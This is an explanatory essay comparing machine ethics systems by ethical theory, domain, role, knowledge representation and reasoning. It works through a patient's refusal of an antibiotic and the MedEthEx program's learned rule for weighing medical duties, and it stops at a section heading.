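# Comparing machine ethics systems by ethical theory, domain, role, knowledge representation and reasoning

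## What machine ethics systems are and why they are compared

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns how people use computers. A machine ethics system is a program or robot whose output is affected by moral considerations that its builders either represented explicitly, for example as rules or quantities to maximise, or deliberately trained it to respond to. Examples include a program that advises hospital staff on a moral problem and control software that stops a robot before it harms someone.

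*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) explains why engineers cannot do this work alone. Engineers build well when they have a specification, but there is no clear specification for good behaviour. A chess program should win games and a robotic vacuum cleaner should clean floors with little supervision. It is harder to specify whether a household robot should rush to a stranger's aid if this delays its owner's errands, or whether the owner should be able to switch that setting off. Ordinary product safety does not answer such questions. A toaster that catches fire is defective, but a robot that moves among people can do harm while every part of it works as designed. The robot will reliably avoid harm only if it takes possible harms into account when selecting its actions. Allen, Wallach and Smit leave open whether machines could ever be genuine moral agents, and see the engineering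 task as getting them to act as if they were.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

Most discussions start from a classification by the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has good or bad effects on people, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The designers of an implicit ethical agent have built a moral concern, usually safety, into a fixed response, such as warning a pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and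 free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human. These categories do not imply that an agent behaves well. For example, Moor calls a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam an implicit unethical agent.

Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for research because full agents might never exist and implicit ones are too modest an aim. Explicit agents also suit comparison, because one can examine what standard a program applies, what follows from it, and whether another program would treat the same case differently. An implicit agent, such as a cash machine that pays out the right sum, contains no moral standard to examine, since its designers did all the moral thinking. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), one of several surveys of the field, accordingly included only systems with an explicit sensitivity to ethical variables.

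Trained systems fit this category less neatly. Moor thought hand-programmed knowledge was perhaps the best route to an explicit agent, though he allowed that a neural network might acquire ethical insight through training. An earlier version of his essay, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, adds that an explicit agent may merely act as if it had general principles, and that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree. Both qualifications matter more now. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) describes hand-written ethical rules as the mainstream until recently, and contrasts them with newer systems that infer moral preferences entirely from human behaviour or text. Such a system may contain no identifiable statement of its principles, so a strict reading of "explicit" would exclude it, and the comparison would miss the direction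 in which the field has moved. If it is included, the reader has to infer its moral standard from what it does.

Some philosophers reject Moor's vocabulary. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all, and Tolmeijer and her co-authors avoid the dispute by writing of "ethical machines". The typology is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks how well it serves regulators under the European Union's AI Act. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts more basically whether "machine ethics" names one coherent project. This is because the weaker notions of it require less for "having an ethics" than people normally would (accepting behaviour without reflection, for instance), while the stronger ones may describe an empty set. Existing systems fit only the weaker notions, so comparing them means comparing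 programs and does not settle whether machines can be moral agents.

### One act, five types of theory

Tolmeijer and colleagues introduce the main types of ethical theory with a scene in which a group of teenagers harasses an elderly man on the subway and a woman comes to his aid. Adherents of each type can approve of what she did, but they differ over why it was right, and the reason determines what input a machine would need. "Type" here means the structure of a moral standard, not its content, so two programs can contain opposite rules and both be duty-based.

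Deontologists, who judge an act by whether it accords with a duty or rule, commend the woman because she fulfilled the duty to help people in distress. A duty-based machine needs a list of rules and a description of the act, which may have to include intentions. In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, John tries to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and tells her the truth. A Kantian would still call this wrong, but a program that stores only John's words and their outcome cannot reach that verdict.

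The rules are harder to program than they look. "Help those in distress" has exceptions, and if the program follows its rules strictly, the programmer must write each exception into the rule, which becomes extremely long. Rules also conflict. On a crowded train, the duty to help the man may clash with the duty not to endanger other passengers. The programmer can rank or weight the rules, but someone must then defend the ranking or weights, which cover only the rules someone thought of beforehand. Engineers distinguish hard constraints, which a program may never violate, from soft ones, which can give way to other goals. Allen and colleagues match hard constraints to what philosophers call absolute duties, and soft ones to prima facie duties. In W. D. Ross's sense, a prima facie duty holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand.

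For a consequentialist the woman acted well because she produced the best balance of well-being: the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. The machine needs a list of the available actions, the people whom each would affect, and some measure of how much. In the simplest version, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham's idea of moral arithmetic, the program computes for each option

total = sum over all persons of (intensity × duration × probability)

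and recommends the option with the highest total. Take some invented figures, with intensity on a scale from −2 to 2 and duration in days. If nobody steps in, the man suffers at −2 for three days with a probability of 0.9, which makes −5.4, and four teenagers enjoy themselves at 1 for a tenth of a day each, which makes +0.4. The total is −5.0. If the woman steps in, suppose that her fright and the remainder of his come to −1.5. She should step in. Now let one of the teenagers film the scene, and let a hundred strangers enjoy the clip as much as the teenagers did. This adds 10 to the first option, which rises to +5.0, and the program recommends leaving the man to his tormentors.

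The sums are correct, but one may doubt the assumption that the small pleasures of many people can outweigh the humiliation of one. This is the aggregation problem. Somebody must also choose what to measure. Thought experiments usually count survivors, but real decisions call for something like well-being, and a different measure can reverse the answer. Somebody must also decide how far into the future the program should look and which outcomes would have happened anyway. A full calculation may take too long, and any shortcuts then need checking too. Even so, Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, written by a robot builder, calls consequentialism the practical choice because a robot can estimate consequences by running a simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with duties or virtues. Simulation is a plausible way to estimate physical consequences, such as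 a collision, but less so for humiliation.

Virtue ethicists evaluate the character of the person who acts. On their view, the woman's intervention was right because it showed benevolence and courage. A machine applying this theory would need its own properties as input, and it is unclear whether a machine has a character to describe. Even in humans, one or more brave acts do not establish courage, because the reasons behind them matter, and the woman may have been showing off to a friend. A programmer could have the machine imitate a virtuous person, but would then have to choose the person and find a way to measure that person's virtue. Nor is it obvious that machines should copy human virtues. Courage, for example, is an odd requirement for a machine that has nothing to fear. Machine ethics researchers have seldom tried to build systems based on virtue ethics. Rules are easier to program,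 and some researchers hold that every virtue can be expressed as a principle anyway.

Particularists deny that any general principle fits every situation, and treat rules as rough guides at best. They too can approve of the woman, but only after looking at this man and these teenagers. If he had been their football coach, laughing along, the same shouting would have been no reason to intervene, and her intervention would have been a mistake. A particularist machine therefore needs the whole situation as input, usually with a stock of earlier cases for comparison. Nobody can supply every case in advance, so the machine must extrapolate to new ones without the generalisations that normally make extrapolation possible. Programs that reason from precedents come closest to this, and more recently some researchers have tried to approximate particularism with neural networks.

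A hybrid system combines two or more of these types. It might give its rules priority and calculate well-being only where the rules conflict, as they did on the crowded train. Other hybrids contain several unranked theories, and their builders have to specify what happens when the theories conflict. A fixed order removes some of that difficulty, but the designer still has to decide when the second theory takes over, and it may lead to a recommendation that the first would rule out. Some builders instead offer a configurable framework, in which whoever installs the system selects the theory.

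Someone who looks only at a program's text can misidentify the type of ethical theory behind it. Rule utilitarians hold that people should follow the rules that maximise well-being in the long run, and a program based on their view could contain exactly the same rules as a Kantian one. This overlap is rare in practice, because nearly all the consequentialist systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues found apply the principle of utility to each act separately.

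### Writing the standard down or training it in

The theory type doesn't specify how the moral standard gets into the machine. For this, the field relies on a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach set out in *Artificial Morality* (2005). In top-down construction, people formulate the standard and translate it into a program that derives verdicts about particular cases. For the subway scene, somebody would write down the duty to help and define "distress" in terms that a program can process. In bottom-up construction, the machine learns from examples, rewards or simulated evolution. The builder might collect thousands of descriptions of scenes on trains, label each as calling for help or not, and train a network on them. Wallach (2007) traces the bottom-up idea to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology, theories of learning, and the common engineering practice of adjusting a system until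 it does what one wants. Hybrid construction combines the two approaches, for example by fixing a framework of values and letting the machine learn how they apply. "Hybrid" can also describe a system that combines duties with consequences, which may still be built wholly top-down.

Top-down systems are predictable and draw on moral knowledge that people already have. But that knowledge is seldom precise enough for a program, and a programmer who makes it precise may lose or distort part of it. Bottom-up systems avoid that step but depend on consistent labels, and a network may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. In *Why Machine Ethics?* Allen, Wallach and Smit suggested that a developmental approach, modelled on the way children acquire a sense of morality, might be the most practicable, though they added that this process is unreliable even in children.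 *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues instead that designers should prefer to write the answers in when the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial ones. That seems right, but it is of little help in disputed cases, where designers most need advice.

### The designer's problem

Suppose a hospital asks a software designer for a program to advise its nurses. She has many examples to draw on, since by 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues had collected 49 papers describing 48 machines, but she has no reason to prefer one of them. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best, and each type of theory is difficult to program in its own way. The choice of technique is also open, for the same reasons.

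Machine ethics systems are hard to compare by testing alone, because it is controversial whether there are objective moral facts to check their answers against. Even those who believe in such facts admit that they are much harder to establish than whether a photograph shows a giraffe. Moor proposed judging a robot as one judges a human decision-maker, by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking for its justifications. He preferred the second method because people often disagree about which decisions are right. Another proposal is a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance allows. Colin Allen and the test's other inventors recognized that this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly and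 a machine that behaved no better would pass.

The hospital's designer can still get answers to narrower questions, such as whether a system only advises or also acts, which moral distinctions its stored knowledge can express, and whether its verdicts follow from the standard its builders gave it.

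## Five dimensions for comparing systems

The hospital's designer can describe any machine ethics system along five dimensions. Ethical theory is the structure of the system's moral standard. Domain is the range of situations its builders prepared it for. Role is what it contributes to a decision. Knowledge representation is the form in which it stores facts, actions and standards. Reasoning is how it gets from these to a verdict, and what that procedure guarantees. Together, the five descriptions make up the system's profile. Tolmeijer and colleagues group much the same features into theory, non-technical aspects and technical aspects. Separating representation from reasoning helps a designer who finds a wrong verdict work out whether the system had no way to state the relevant distinction, or could state it but failed to draw the conclusion.

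### The refusal case

A patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably cure his infection. The nurse can accept the refusal or try again to change his mind, but she may not force the drug on him. In variant A the patient is competent, knows what the infection may do to him and has thought his refusal through. In variant B he refuses because of an irrational fear of the drug. The nurse should accept the refusal in A and try again in B.

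Medical ethics supports this pair of answers. The case is adapted from *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), which counts a patient's decision as fully autonomous only if he understands his situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment. He must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from others or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears. A clinical case study from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, draws a similar line. Patients with decision-making capacity may refuse even life-saving care, but a patient with false beliefs about what will happen without treatment lacks that capacity. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* instead assumes that the patient is competent even when his decision is less than fully autonomous, which is why the nurse in B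 may only persuade him. If he lacked capacity altogether, somebody else might have to decide for him.

One variant would not be enough. In the original example, the patient refuses on long-standing religious grounds, and Anderson and colleagues hold that the healthcare worker should accept this even though he will probably die. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) retells the example but concludes that the nurse should try again, because the patient may not foresee the consequences and his decision is therefore less than fully autonomous. Each answer is reasonable for one kind of patient, but the description "a patient refuses an antibiotic" fits both kinds.

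The following illustrative scores use the scale of Anderson and colleagues, which runs from −2 for a serious violation of a duty to +2 for its maximal satisfaction. For autonomy, accepting a patient's refusal scores +2 if the healthcare worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't, while trying again always scores −1.

| Variant and action | Autonomy | Benefit | Avoiding harm | Sum |
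|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accept | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A: try again | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B: accept | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B: try again | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A program that only adds up the scores recommends trying again in both variants. The margin is one point in A and two in B, but the nurse gets the same advice about both patients. To pass the test, a system must give different advice for A and B. A program that always recommended accepting the refusal would also fail.

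Giving autonomy more weight fixes the choices in A and B, but not for the original patient, who will probably die. With a weight of 1.5, accepting beats trying again in A by 1 to 0.5, and trying again wins in B by 0.5 to −0.5. Any weight between 4/3 and 2 produces the same choices. For the dying patient, Anderson and colleagues score accepting his refusal at −2 for both benefit and avoiding harm, and trying again at +2 for both. To get the answer they consider correct, the weight on autonomy must exceed 8/3, but B requires a weight below 2. Adjusting the other two weights doesn't help, because autonomy's weight would have to exceed four thirds of their sum for the dying patient and be less than their sum in B, which is impossible with positive weights. These two cases prove Anderson and colleagues' claim that linear weights are not expressive enough to capture how these duties relate.

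### Ethical theory: the name and the code

The entry for ethical theory can be duties, consequences, virtues, case-by-case judgement or a mixture of these. A profile needs separate entries for the theory that a system's authors name and the standard that its code applies, because the two can differ.

ETHAN, for example, is a program that helps an unmanned aircraft choose among emergency plans. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, trace its ethics to Ross's prima facie duties. As they describe it, the code ranks ethical concerns, prefers plans that violate lower-ranked concerns over plans that violate higher-ranked ones, and breaks ties by counting violations. Ross gave no such ranking because he thought that which duty is weightier depends on the case. ETHAN's ranking can change with the context, which restores some of this flexibility, but within a context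 even a slight violation of a higher-ranked concern outweighs any violation of a lower-ranked one.

Conversely, a standard that begins as a strict ranking can become a sum of penalties when it is coded. Asimov's three laws require a robot to protect humans, to obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Nallur describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield gave a humanoid robot these laws by coding each violation as a negative utility, with the largest penalty for harm to a human. With hypothetical penalties of 100 for an injured person and 10 for a disobeyed order, a program that adds up penalties would treat eleven disobeyed orders as worse than one injury, which Asimov's laws would never allow. Whether this can happen in practice depends on the size of the penalties and on how many violations can occur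 together. A profile of such a robot would list Asimov's laws as its named theory and a calculation of consequences as its coded standard.

Sometimes the programming technique favours an ethical theory before the builders have chosen one. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, and its builders can try to instil ethics by attaching rewards to outcomes. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that this suits consequentialism, since the rewards depend only on what an action brings about. It would be harder to use this method to build a robot that keeps promises for their own sake.

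The coded standard decides what advice the nurse gets, so it should count for more in a comparison than the named theory. The named theory is still worth recording because it shows what the builders intended. Differences between the two also suggest where to look for verdicts the builders would reject.

### Domain and role

A system's domain is the range of situations for which its builders supplied moral and factual knowledge, such as medicine, war, road traffic or engineering practice. Some builders choose no particular domain. A narrow domain makes the work easier. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree more than specialists in other areas of applied ethics do, and partly because healthcare workers usually have the information the program needs. Nallur adds that people expect different ethics from an autonomous vehicle and a healthcare robot, and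 suggests developing an ethics for each domain as a step towards machines that behave ethically.

When a system has "no particular domain", its builders may have left others to supply the domain knowledge. *ApplE* (2025) presents an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and their relations, for describing events and the ethical considerations that bear on them. The ontology is meant to work in any domain, but a hospital would still have to supply the facts about antibiotics and patients. Producing judgements also requires a separate algorithm.

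The ethical governor could be described as one general system or two specialised ones. Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed it to stop autonomous weapons from using force unlawfully. Arkin and a colleague later rebuilt it to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that the basic architecture stayed the same. If a system's domain depends on the knowledge it is given, the second description is better, because the laws of war don't apply to caregiving.

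A system's role is what it contributes to a decision. In the refusal case, an adviser tells the nurse which action is preferable and leaves the choice to her. A judge takes an action that someone else describes and either labels it acceptable or unacceptable or rates it on a scale. A selector picks one action from a list. A governor vetoes actions, and might block a message that a hospital robot was about to send to the patient. An executing system would speak to the patient itself. A program can combine several of these roles.

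A system's role determines what happens when it reaches no verdict. Anderson and colleagues recommend starting with advisers, in part because an adviser can hand a disputed case back to the human user. A governor needs a default, so an action it cannot judge will go ahead if the governor allows everything to which it finds no objection, but not if it blocks everything it cannot approve.

The names that builders give their systems are an unreliable guide to role. For example, the military governor vetoes actions that another part of the machine proposes. Its clinical version, which its builders call an "intervening" governor, is meant for patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. These patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss signals they would normally pick up, and the relationship suffers. The clinical governor responds to cues such as raised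 voices by choosing a remark or gesture for a robot to make, and otherwise does nothing. Because it selects actions rather than vetoing them, it should have a different entry under role.

### Knowledge representation: what a system can state

Two systems can share a theory, a domain and a role and still differ in which patients they can distinguish. This depends on the expressiveness of their form of representation, meaning which morally relevant distinctions it can encode.

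The least expressive form is a fixed list of numbers, or vector, such as the three scores for each action in the refusal case. Vectors are easy to calculate with, but they omit everything except the listed quantities. A patient who refuses out of irrational fear and one who refuses because his relatives are pressing him both score +1 for autonomy. The nurse might reassure the first and ask the second one's relatives to leave the room, but a program with only the scores cannot advise her to treat them differently. On a five-point scale, the difference between two actions on one duty can take nine values, from −4 to +4. Three duties therefore give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible cases, and any two patients with the same three differences get the same verdict.

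Propositional logic works with whole statements, each true or false, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". Fear and pressure can now be separate statements with separate rules: if the patient refuses and fear is the cause, reassure him; if he refuses and pressure is the cause, speak to him alone. But the logic does not represent the parts of a statement, such as which patient it is about. "Patient 1 refuses" and "patient 2 refuses" are unrelated symbols, so the programmer has to write every rule again for every patient.

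Logic programs use rules with variables, so one rule can cover all patients, and the rules can include times and exceptions. A rule might require the nurse to accept a refusal unless there is evidence that fear caused it. At nine o'clock there is no such evidence, and the program recommends accepting the refusal. At ten the patient says he thinks the drug will poison him, and the program withdraws its recommendation. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic, because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. Once a program represents the order of events, it can also represent what causes what. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) describes a logic program for this purpose. Any standard that forbids harm as a means to a good end needs this causal information, because a list of outcomes does not show which caused which.

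First-order logic allows "every" and "some" without the restrictions that logic programs place on them, and lets one occur inside the other, as in "for every patient who refuses, some clinician has explained the risks to him." In this respect it is more expressive than a typical logic program, but classical first-order logic has no built-in way to withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up. The levels therefore form only a rough order.

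Quantified modal logic adds operators that apply to whole statements, such as "the nurse believes that" and "it is obligatory that". In variant B, the patient may falsely believe that the antibiotic is poison, and the nurse may know that he believes this. A modal logic can represent all of this without concluding that the antibiotic is poison. Some moral standards are hard to express without such operators. The doctrine of double effect permits certain actions with harmful side effects, and *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) requires, among other things, that the agent intend only the good effects and prefer not to have had to act. Scores for outcomes don't record such intentions or preferences.

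Free text can state nearly all of these things, along with the patient's tone of voice, his history with doctors and anything else somebody writes down. But unlike a logic, it has no exact rules for which conclusions follow from a set of statements. Different readers take "Respect a refusal unless the patient isn't really himself" to imply different things, and a language model may also interpret it differently on different occasions.

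Some systems do not fit any one level. Fuzzy systems, for example, let a statement be true to a degree, so "this fear is irrational" might hold at 0.6. This puts numbers inside a logic and suits moral concepts with vague boundaries. However, *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions are still missing. MedEthEx, the program that Anderson and colleagues built for the refusal dilemma, uses two levels. It stores each case as a vector of scores and its moral principle as clauses of first-order logic. The clauses can combine the scores in ways that a weighted sum cannot, but the scores are their only input, so MedEthEx cannot separate fear from pressure either.

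Even with a more expressive language, someone still has to describe the patient. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* argues that formalising a problem, with all its relevant subtleties, is as difficult as formalising the moral rule. Dennis and Slavkovik find that machine ethics papers generally assume, mostly implicitly, that complex and nuanced information about the situation is already available. In the refusal case, someone has to notice the patient's fear, decide that it is irrational and enter this into the system, so much of the moral judgement is made before the system starts reasoning.

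### Reasoning: what a system guarantees

The last dimension, reasoning, is how a system gets from its stored knowledge to a verdict. The system may do arithmetic, prove theorems, compare the case with precedents, or pass a description of the case through a trained network, and these methods offer different guarantees.

A system is sound if every verdict it derives follows from its encoded standard and facts. It is complete if it can derive every verdict that follows from them.

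A type of question, such as whether a verdict follows from a set of rules, is decidable in a given language if some procedure always gives the correct yes or no answer after finitely many steps. A program may still not use that procedure, or may run out of time.

A set of rules and facts is consistent if it does not imply contradictory verdicts. Consistency matters more in a program than in everyday life, where people manage despite contradictory rules. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. A sound theorem prover with an inconsistent rulebook can therefore derive that the nurse must accept the refusal, that she must not accept it, and any unrelated statement, all of which follow validly from the rulebook.

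Coverage is the share of situations in the domain for which the encoded knowledge yields a verdict. If a program's rules concern only adults and the patient is fifteen, no verdict follows from the rules, so a complete system correctly derives none. Improving the prover cannot close this gap in coverage.

A system is morally adequate if the standard and facts encoded in it are right. None of the other properties guarantees this. For example, a program whose only rule is that the nurse should always try again gives the wrong advice about the patient in A, even though it recommends everything that follows from the rule and nothing else, stops immediately, never contradicts itself, and covers every refusal.

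Published papers use these words in other senses. Anderson and colleagues call an ethical theory complete if it tells people how to act in any dilemma, which is full coverage. Later in the same article, they call a learned rule complete if it covers all the positive training examples, and consistent if it covers none of the negative ones. Nallur calls an agent "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, including those its designer did not anticipate, which combines coverage with moral adequacy. Readers could easily assume that two systems described as "complete" have the same property.

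Theorem proving and model checking give the strongest guarantees. A model checker automatically and exhaustively tests whether a formal model has a stated property. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds on earlier work that reduces moral permissibility to this kind of test. A formula expresses a moral principle, a model describes a plan, and the checker determines whether the model satisfies the formula. If the principle forbids intrinsically bad acts and the plan includes a lie, the program can trace the failure to the stored statement that lying is bad.

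Dennis and Slavkovik describe such systems as correct by virtue of their reasoning process. They do not describe Arkin's governor this way, because its reasoning is not based on a formal logical theory. They also require that the concepts supplied to a system correctly capture the values of the community it serves. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that all proofs in machine ethics presuppose a correct and widely accepted specification. Dennis and Fisher observe that programmers can make errors both when they try to express their values as rules and when they implement those rules. A proof can rule out implementation errors, but whether the rules themselves are correct is a question of moral adequacy.

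Systems that learn are harder to place on this dimension, because soundness has no clear meaning for a network without stated principles from which its verdicts could follow. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a borderline example, an architecture that learns a set of moral reasons, infers obligations from them, and uses dedicated components to guarantee that the program complies. The guarantee covers the step from obligation to action, but not whether the program learned the right reasons.

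### When failure to prove becomes permission

Incompleteness sounds like a mild fault, since an incomplete system only leaves some things out. The following small program shows how it can produce a wrong verdict. The program has three rules:

1. Trying again is forbidden if the refusal is autonomous.
2. A refusal is autonomous if the patient understands the risks and is free of irrational fear.
3. A patient understands the risks if a doctor has explained them and he has repeated them correctly.

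According to the patient's record in variant A, a doctor explained the risks, the patient repeated them correctly, and he is free of irrational fear. The third rule implies that he understands the risks, the second that his refusal is autonomous, and the first that the nurse is forbidden to try again.

The programmer adds another instruction to treat an action as permitted if the prover does not prove that it is forbidden. She also wants quick answers, so she makes the prover stop after applying two rules. The prover works backwards from the question of whether trying again is forbidden. It applies the first rule and searches for an autonomous refusal, then applies the second and searches for a patient who understands the risks. It reaches its limit there without finding a proof, so the program's answer to the nurse is that she may try again.

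The prover is sound but incomplete. Any action it proves forbidden is forbidden by the rules, but it can fail to find such a proof. The added instruction treats a missing proof as permission. This makes the program as a whole unsound, because it permitted an action that its own standard forbids.

Treating what one cannot prove as false is a standard technique in logic programming, where it is often reasonable. If a complete timetable lists no train at noon, there is no train at noon. The technique needs a prover that finds every proof and a record that contains every relevant fact. Suppose the programmer removes the time limit, but a doctor forgets to record that he explained the risks. The prohibition then does not follow from the stored knowledge, and the system will let the nurse try again even with a complete prover. The nurse would see no difference, but the error now comes from a missing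 fact rather than from the reasoning.

The programmer could reverse the default and forbid whatever the program cannot prove to be permitted. The same time limit would then produce wrong prohibitions, which may be just as harmful if the forbidden action is calling a doctor. She could also add a third answer, "undetermined", which works well in an adviser because the nurse can take over.

### Why expressive languages cost more

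The time limit in the example was arbitrary, since three rules need no such limit. In more expressive languages, some limit is often unavoidable.

A program can settle any question in propositional logic by checking every combination of true and false statements, so the logic is decidable. With 20 statements there are 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, about a million, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Other methods are usually much faster, but no known method avoids this explosive growth in every case. First-order logic can describe infinitely many individuals, so there is no finite list of combinations to check. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no procedure can decide every question in it. Complete provers for first-order logic will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise they may search forever, and no general method can determine whether to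 keep waiting. Quantified modal logic normally contains first-order logic and is then undecidable too, and it also requires keeping track of what each person believes and what ought to be the case.

If one language can express everything that another can, and more, reasoning in it is at least as hard, because any method that answers all questions in the richer language also answers all questions in the poorer one. The additional questions usually make reasoning harder. Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by using restricted versions of a language, such as rules without "or" in their conclusions, and by checking a single, fully described plan instead of proving something about all possible situations.

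The moral standard also affects how much computation a system needs. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) collects results on how hard it is to check whether a plan is permissible. The problem is PSPACE-complete for a utilitarian standard, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. It is co-NP-complete for a standard of avoiding harm, which computer scientists generally believe to be easier. The difference makes sense because a utilitarian has to establish that no alternative plan would turn out better, while someone who only wants to avoid harm can focus on the plan in hand. These results concern the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. The paper concludes that developers should aim for the best result that limited resources allow.

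How much this matters depends on the system's role. Dennis and Fisher note that a system advising a committee may have minutes to deliberate, whereas a robot trying to prevent an accident has a fraction of a second. Such a robot may have to act before it finishes reasoning, so its builders must decide in advance what it should do in that case.

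## Duties weighed by rules learned from ethicists: MedEthEx and GenEth

The refusal case comes from the dilemma MedEthEx was built to resolve, so the hospital's designer might look at that program first. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built it as part of a series that began with a much simpler program.

### Jeremy and W.D.

Jeremy, named after Jeremy Bentham, uses Bentham's moral arithmetic to maximise pleasure. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the user enters each available action and each person it affects, then picks one of five degrees of pleasure or displeasure and one of three degrees of likelihood. Jeremy converts the degree of pleasure or displeasure to a number from −2 to 2 and the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It then multiplies and adds as in the subway example, but without a separate figure for duration.

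If the nurse enters the refusal case into Jeremy, accepting the refusal scores −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, because the infection is very likely to make the patient very miserable. He may take the drug if she tries again, so the same misery is only somewhat likely and the total is −1.0. Jeremy recommends trying again in both variants, because the infection hurts a thoughtful patient as much as a frightened one. The Andersons' more drastic objection was that a program that only adds up pleasure could recommend killing one person to save five, which most ethicists think would violate that person's rights.

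Their next program, W.D., which Tolmeijer and colleagues date to 2004, follows W. D. Ross instead. Ross listed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. W.D. weighs these duties against each other, but Ross gave no weights and told people to settle conflicts by intuition. The Andersons object that people could then do as they like and claim that the convenient duty weighs most. Assigning each duty a number does not remove this difficulty. A program might recommend breaking a promise because doing good weighs 2 and keeping promises weighs 1, but it could not explain to a user why doing good weighs twice as much. Also, no fixed set of positive weights gives the right advice about both the dying patient and variant B.

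### How MedEthEx learns its rule

The Andersons' solution was to use ethicists' verdicts on particular cases to learn how duties combine. For MedEthEx they replaced Ross's list with three of the four principles of biomedical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed: avoiding harm, benefiting the patient, and respecting autonomy. MedEthEx leaves out the fourth, justice, and deals with one type of dilemma, a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment.

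The program first needs a score for each action on each duty, on the same scale as in the refusal case. Each score has a fixed meaning. On avoiding harm, for example, −2 means the action will probably cause severe harm that someone could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. The nurse answers MedEthEx's questions about the patient, and the program converts her answers into scores using a scheme based on ethicists' knowledge.

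MedEthEx then subtracts one action's scores from the other's. For the dying patient, subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4 on harm, −4 on benefit and +3 on autonomy, so trying again is better on harm and benefit, and accepting is better on autonomy.

The verdicts came from the project's own ethicist and from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Besides the dying patient who refuses treatment on religious grounds, the Andersons used three other patients. One refuses a drug that could only relieve some symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept his refusal because so little is at stake. Another has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that the cancer is gone. The last has a large benign growth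 on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple surgery, and his doctor thinks depression is the reason. The doctor should try again to change the minds of both these patients.

| Patient | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying, religious refusal | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Passing virus, false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Incurable cancer, denial | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
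| Facial growth, depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Each row gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's, and is a positive training case, meaning an example of one action being preferable to another. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and produces a negative case, so four verdicts yield eight examples.

Inductive logic programming is a machine learning technique that searches for a logical rule to fit such examples, one that is true of every positive case and no negative case. The search, which the Andersons describe most fully for their later program GenEth, starts from a rule that is true of everything. In MedEthEx, this would be a rule that requires a difference of at least −4 on each duty. The program raises these minimums until the rule excludes all the negative cases. If the rule then excludes some positive cases too, the program adds an alternative clause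 for them and repeats the search.

For example, setting the minimum for autonomy at 3 excludes all four negative cases, whose autonomy differences are −3, −2, +2 and +2. But it also excludes every positive case except the dying patient's, so the other three need further clauses. MedEthEx ended up with four. One action is preferable to another if its differences reach all the minimums in at least one row:

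| Clause | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | any | −2 |
| 4 | any | 3 | −2 |

As Anderson and colleagues put it, the healthcare worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

### The refusal case under the rule

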